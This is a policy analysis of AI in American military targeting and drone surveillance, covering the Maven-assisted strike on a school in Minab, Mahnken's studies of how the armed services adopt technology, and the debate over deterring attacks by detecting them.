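American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), they used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together the forces for each strike. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, although many teams were working at once and planners had presumably chosen some targets long before. The caution about new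 technology that Mahnken described is hard to see in these figures. His 2024 commission had valued AI partly for its speed.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg later reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. That newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, also summarises Bloomberg's findings as a combination of old data, old images and Maven. Newsweek also cited ignored warnings.

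Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both could be true if the software worked as intended but used information that was years out of date. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, so outsiders could not say how much AI was to blame.

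If Petraeus is right, a human was at the centre of the decision, and that did not protect the children. The PLA Daily promises the same arrangement. A person can have the final say but too little time or recent information to disagree with the machine's recommendation. It would be more informative to know how long the reviewer had, whether a recent photograph was available, and how often reviewers rejected Maven's proposals.

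US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could help catch mistakes if it uses newer or different information, but it will probably miss them if it relies on the same old records.

The missile strike on the school in Minab shows that a tradition of treating war as an art does not by itself protect an army from relying too heavily on software. It does not show that Americans are as prone as anyone to the error Mahnken feared, because American leaders had already chosen war by then, and there is no sign in these reports that AI had persuaded them they would win.

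### How the armed services shape their technology

Mahnken's earlier historical work described an America more focused on technology than the one in his testimony. According to the publisher's description of Mahnken (2010), *Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945*, first published in 2008, no nation in recent history has put greater emphasis on technology in planning and waging war. The book covers the American armed services from the atomic bomb to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Tovy's (2012) review, Mahnken's main claim is that technology influenced the culture of each service, but the services did more to adapt technology to their own purposes. Mahnken uses "culture" to mean things like a service's experience, doctrine, education and even ceremonies.

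One of Mahnken's cases is the US Navy's response to nuclear weapons. In the 1950s American strategy relied on the threat of nuclear attack, which was mainly the Air Force's job, and the chief enemy was a land power, so the Navy had trouble explaining what it was for. It gained a nuclear role by developing the Polaris missile and putting it on nuclear-powered submarines. The Army, which was shrinking, did something similar with short-range nuclear missiles, nuclear mines and nuclear artillery shells. Both services used the weapons that had threatened them to justify their existence.

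Tovy objects that the Cold War did not simply reward the services that adopted the newest weapons. Because both superpowers had nuclear arsenals, they also competed with conventional forces, and the aircraft carrier, which some people had written off, became valuable again. A carrier could bring aircraft close to a crisis without needing permission to use a base on land. Six carriers were near Taiwan during the August 1958 crisis. This is a good objection to the view that a service needs new technology to stay relevant. It is a weaker objection to Mahnken's main claim, because the Navy kept its carriers by working out a strategy that needed them.

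The other case comes from Vietnam, where both Air Force and Navy pilots were shooting down too few enemy aircraft for each one they lost. The Air Force looked for better technology, while the Navy worked on tactics and trained its pilots differently. In the last year of the war, the Navy's ratio of kills to losses was far better than the Air Force's, according to HistoryNet's review of *Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945*. The services did not fly identical missions, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, they differed in whether they trusted equipment or people to solve the same problem, which makes it harder to speak of a single American approach.

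Echevarria's *Reconsidering the American Way of War* gives another reason to be wary of claims about national styles of warfare. It surveys American wars from 1775 to 2014 and rejects several popular generalisations, including the idea that Americans fight with overwhelming force. The claim that Americans put people at the centre of warfare needs the same kind of checking, though Echevarria was not reviewing Mahnken's book.

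If the book's argument holds for AI, each service will use AI to do more of what it already values. A service that values hitting many targets will use it to hit more, and one that values judgement may use it to train officers. By the same reasoning, PLA officers have a professional interest in insisting that AI cannot replace commanders, much as the American Army in the 1950s had an interest in showing that soldiers still mattered. Xi has the opposite interest if he wants a check on officers he does not trust.

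Mahnken said at the hearing that each country's culture would shape its use of AI. Extending that claim to services and factions is an inference from his book, which is only about the United States, and he did not make that argument at the hearing. If the inference is sound, the PLA's theory of war is a poor guide to how far it will trust AI. A better guide would be what happens to a Chinese officer who overrules the software in an exercise and turns out to be wrong.

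## Using drones to deter attack by watching for it

A leader who overrates his army may still hold back if he expects to be caught preparing an attack. Mahnken and his co-authors have developed this idea, deterrence by detection, in three CSBA studies, and AI has a more definite role in it than in the rest of his work. In *Deterrence by Detection*, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) proposed that the United States and its allies keep large surveillance drones flying near China and Russia. They offered this as one of the new operational concepts that the 2018 commission had called for.

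Taiwan and the Baltic states are close to the countries that threaten them and far from the United States, so China or Russia might seize territory in a fait accompli before American forces could arrive. American leaders would then have to accept the loss or fight a larger war against a nuclear power to reverse it. Grey-zone activity poses a similar problem, but more slowly. China has used fishing fleets and a maritime militia to press its claims at sea, and Russia at first denied taking part in the fighting in Ukraine. By the time other governments agree on who is doing what, it may be too late to stop the activity.

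Under the proposal, drones would patrol openly so that the rival knew they were there. Their radars and cameras would look for signs of an attack, such as landing craft gathering in ports opposite Taiwan or missile units leaving their garrisons. A sighting would give the allies time to move forces and pictures to publish. The drones would only need to detect enough of these signs to make the rival's leader hesitate. If he expected the allies to respond this way, he would have reason to doubt that he could win quickly or escape blame, and might decide not to attack.

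Drones can deter an attack only if the adversary knows about them, even though spy aircraft usually work better unnoticed. Lynch and Morrison (2023) point out in *Deterrence Through AI-Enabled Detection and Attribution* that deterrence depends on clearly communicating capability and credibility.

Despite its name, deterrence by detection is better understood as a support for deterrence by denial and by punishment than as a third kind. Denial makes an attack look futile, while punishment makes a rival expect to suffer for it even if it succeeds. Detection can help with denial by giving defenders time to get into position, and with punishment by providing good evidence, which makes it easier for allies to agree on sanctions.

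### Ninety-two aircraft

Mahnken and his co-authors chose three areas in Asia (the Taiwan Strait and the South and East China Seas) and three in Europe (the Baltic region, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean). They assigned 46 aircraft to each continent, with four for each regular patrol and some in reserve. They took annual operating costs from the Congressional Budget Office.

| Aircraft | Number | Annual cost of each | Total |
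|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 34 | $7.8 million | $265.2 million |
| MQ-4C Triton | 26 | $25.1 million | $652.6 million |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | 18 | $25.1 million | $451.8 million |
| MQ-1C Gray Eagle | 14 | $4.3 million | $60.2 million |
| All | 92 | | about $1.43 billion |

They had no separate figure for the Triton, the Navy's version of the Global Hawk, so they assumed it costs the same to fly. Almost half of the total depends on that assumption.

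Mahnken and colleagues say the plan should need no extra spending, because the Pentagon already pays to fly these aircraft and would only have to use them differently. They add the condition "assuming it kept them flying", but the Air Force was planning to retire drones of this kind. If the plan saved 18 Global Hawks from retirement, their $452 million a year would be a new expense. As with the American bombers and Soviet air defences, the cost depends on what the government would otherwise have done.

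Not all the aircraft were in service. The 26 Tritons were to come from a planned fleet of 68, and the Navy had only just sent its first two to Guam. The estimate also leaves out some of the data links and data processing, the parts that would use AI. Moving drones to Asia also leaves fewer for other places. In 2023, three years before the war with Iran, Mahnken and his co-authors described operations in the Middle East as a lower priority.

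Even 92 aircraft would leave gaps in surveillance. The plan's premise is that rivals behave better when they know someone is watching them "constantly". Mahnken and his co-authors define a category of 24-hour surveillance, but their plan does not assign it to any area. Aircraft would visit the Taiwan Strait several times a day, but would visit the Chinese coast, where an invasion force would assemble, only periodically.

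General Atomics makes 48 of the 92 aircraft, the Reapers and Gray Eagles, and Northrop Grumman makes the rest. General Atomics also supplied the cover photographs for the 2020 and 2023 studies. The hourly flying costs that make drones look much cheaper than crewed aircraft come from what a footnote calls an "industry estimate". CSBA takes money from corporations as well as from foundations and government agencies, but the 2020 study does not name them. The photographs are not evidence that General Atomics paid CSBA, but it would be sensible to check the cost comparison against figures from a source that does not sell drones.

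### Sorting the pictures and sharing them

The 2020 study discusses AI only briefly. It mentions data analytics and algorithms that would pick out objects and events of interest, but says little about how these would work. *Implementing Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) gives the subject a whole chapter, because drones that fly for more than a day at a time produce far more material than people can examine. Many of the officials who decided where to point the sensors were still tracking requests in spreadsheets that they emailed to each other daily, and one mistyped character could send an aircraft to look at the wrong target.

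They wanted AI to help decide where a drone should look and to prepare the data its sensors collect. In one of their examples, a drone on patrol films a merchant ship. Software identifies the type of ship and checks whether such ships usually sail there at that time of year. If not, the software directs the drone's sensors to identify the particular ship, looks up the ship's recent voyages and port calls, and only then alerts an analyst. Software could also let one ground crew run several patrols at once.

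Some of this existed by 2020, when General Atomics tested a pod called Agile Condor on a Reaper drone. The pod identified objects of interest on board and sent only those to the ground, which saves bandwidth and analysts' time. The risk is that nobody sees what the software discards, so an enemy who learned what it ignores would know how to hide.

Mahnken and colleagues left difficult inferences and ethical decisions to people, and thought the AI revolution still felt "impossibly far away" to an ordinary intelligence analyst. It has since come much closer. They described Maven, the targeting system later used in Iran, as a project that had labelled 150,000 images by hand to help find Islamic State targets. Regular drone patrols might also help with the problem of outdated pictures, reported after the Minab strike, by supplying newer ones.

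Allies need to see the same pictures if those pictures are to help unite them. The 2021 study proposed a "neighbourhood watch" of regional centres, from New Delhi to Tokyo, that would combine and share information about activity at sea. Algorithms could remove details that reveal the source, so that more countries could receive the information.

Sharp, Mahnken and Sadov (2023) explained in *Extending Deterrence by Detection* why sharing intelligence with allies is so slow. Intelligence software sometimes labels unclassified data as secret, so analysts have to produce one version for their own commanders and another for allies. The officers who approve releases often work in distant time zones, and allies may wait 24 hours or more for information that is useless by then. AI could write the allies' version quickly, but someone would still have to approve its release.

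To get around this, they proposed relying more on commercial satellite images, which are not secret. The United States, Australia, Japan and India had announced a scheme in 2022 to share such data with countries in the region, mainly to combat illegal fishing and other problems at sea. Sharp and his co-authors suggested adding three drones run by a contractor, for about $50 million a year. They divided the South China Sea into a grid, weighted each square by its importance, and compared possible bases and aircraft. Drones flying from the Philippines did best by most measures, but three of them could not cover the important waters near Vietnam. Covering the whole grid in one round of flights would take 14 drones.

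### Detection without the will to respond

In December 2021 Emily Harding criticised this approach in *Bad Idea*, part of a series on bad ideas in national security from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute. She argued that the United States lacked both the technical capability to watch so much territory and a credible will to act on what it saw. She wrote that the necessary sensors and AI were "merely hypothesized", and that if the drones missed something, the rival would learn that it could carry on. She added that Russia and China had shown that they could deny well-documented behaviour and suffer little for it.

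Harding's first objection is outdated where it concerns AI, since software now sorts military intelligence on a large scale, but the shortage of aircraft remains. Her second objection is stronger, although she overstated it by claiming that the concept "assumes that detection is enough". Sharp and colleagues replied that the earlier studies had called the idea far from a panacea and had stressed that warning gives the allies time to gather forces. They wrote that detection and retaliation are inseparable. Harding later added a note saying that deterrence is impossible without detection, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

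An example shows why the will to respond matters so much. Suppose a leader thinks he has a 90 percent chance of being detected in time, but that detection has only a 20 percent chance of bringing an effective response. He then faces an 18 percent chance of being stopped or punished. Perfect surveillance would increase that to only 20 percent, whereas a 50 percent chance of a response would increase it to 45 percent with no better surveillance.

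Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months after Harding's article, even though detection had worked about as well as anyone could ask. Trachtenberg's *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"* (2023) describes how the United States released satellite photographs and a great deal of declassified intelligence. News organisations reported the likely invasion routes, and even that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border. Russian forces moved into Belarus and troops stayed on after an exercise, which were two of the warning signs that Mahnken, Sharp and Kim had listed in 2020.

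Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, concludes that the concept is a "mirage". Sharp and his co-authors instead blame the weak threat of retaliation for the failure to deter Russia. They add that the disclosures helped the allies agree on what was happening and so respond faster once the war began. Their explanation seems right for Ukraine. President Biden had said that he would not send American troops to fight, so extra warning could not help them block the invasion. It might help American forces block an attack on Taiwan, if American leaders chose to defend the island.

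But the reply makes the theory hard to test. If a rival holds back, the theory's supporters can credit the surveillance, and if the rival attacks, they can blame the threat behind the surveillance. The 2020 study also made a more hopeful claim about Ukraine, that one drone patrol over the Black Sea and central Ukraine "can deter escalation" in the east of the country. The war there is strong evidence against relying on exposure to deter a determined aggressor that expects to withstand the consequences, though it does not refute the more modest claim that detection helps a credible threat.

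The evidence from smaller provocations is thin. Trachtenberg cites an article by Bilal Saab and Frank McKenzie, a retired general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East. They credited drone flights with restraining Iran in 2019, and noted that Iran did not attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq after American warnings in 2022. Nobody outside Iran's government knows whether it would have attacked otherwise. Trachtenberg also says exposing an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk did nothing to stop the cheating, but in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Exposure may work better when a government wants something from its accusers.

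### Drones as a tripwire

These drones are slow, easy to see on radar and poorly defended. Mahnken and colleagues accept this but argue that it can be an advantage. The drones would do most of their work before a war, and a rival who shot one down would reveal his aggressive intent and be blamed for escalating. CSIS had published a defence of using such drones in contested areas as early as 2017, in the same series on bad ideas. Harding doubted that the rival would be blamed, since many people might see the country flying drones along someone else's border as the aggressor.

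Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on a Reaper over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the Americans had to crash it into the water. The Reaper still served part of its purpose, because the United States could publish its video of the Russian pilots. But the United States did not respond with force to either loss. Houthi forces in Yemen have since shot down several more Reapers.

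Mahnken and his co-authors like drones partly because losing one kills nobody and is less likely to start a war. But for the same reason, a rival has less to fear from shooting one down, so a drone's presence can be a weak deterrent even if it observes well. Large numbers would help because surveillance could continue after a few losses, but the plan allows only four aircraft for the patrol over the Taiwan Strait.

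### Watching nuclear forces

Rebecca Hersman and Reja Younis (2021) raised a more serious danger in CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence*. A nuclear power feels safe partly because it can hide some of its weapons and be sure of striking back. If drones followed those weapons, even by accident, its leaders might fear a disarming first strike, and in a crisis they might feel pressure to use the weapons before losing them. General Atomics helped pay for this paper, which shows that research it funds can reach unfavorable conclusions.

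The danger would not be only accidental. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim wanted to watch Chinese movements, including those of the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. They also listed Bohai Bay, where China has tested submarine-launched missiles, as an area of interest. The better AI becomes at learning the habits of missile units from surveillance records, the more useful those records would be for destroying the units.

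The 2021 study had already argued that surveillance was unlikely to provoke escalation, because the drones would watch from outside China's territory and the two countries already spied on each other extensively without regular crises. This is reassuring about ordinary patrols, but it does not answer the nuclear worry, since surveillance that China tolerates in calm times may look like preparation for an attack when war seems close. Hersman and Younis suggest that governments discuss limits on risky surveillance of nuclear forces. Such limits would give the network less warning, because missile movements are among the signs it is meant to detect.

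### Hiding from better sensors

AI should make it easier to find military forces, and commercial companies have already shown how. After Chinese and Indian troops clashed in the Himalayas in June 2020, HawkEye 360's satellites picked up radio signals typical of Chinese forces. The company then directed another firm's satellite to photograph the valley, and the images showed armoured vehicles and artillery arriving in breach of an agreement made that month. Software could coordinate satellites in this way much faster and far more often.

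The side being watched can also adapt. Ships broadcast their identity and position through a tracking system designed to prevent collisions. According to Sharp and colleagues, China passed a law in 2021 encouraging its vessels to switch this system off in waters it claims, and said the aim was to frustrate foreign intelligence. Radar and radio-detecting satellites can still find a ship that has stopped broadcasting, but identifying it takes more work. As AI makes convincing fake images easier to produce, a government caught on camera will find it easier to dismiss real ones as fake. Chinese researchers have also studied deterrence by detection for China's own use.

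An army can also hide its preparations by making them look routine. Suppose China holds 40 large exercises for every real preparation to invade, and an AI system flags 95 percent of the real preparations and 5 percent of the exercises. The system would raise about two false alarms for every true one, so each alarm would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being real. Halving the false alarm rate would raise that to about one in two. China could cancel the improvement by holding twice as many exercises, but that would use fuel and wear out its equipment.

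In the 2021 study, Mahnken and colleagues consider a related trick, in which China moves forces to see whether anyone notices. If nobody reacts, Chinese leaders may conclude that they can do the same in a real attack. The study recommends using public statements and released intelligence to show that someone was watching. But each release may help China work out what the sensors can see, so the allies would have to decide how much future warning to give up for deterrence now.
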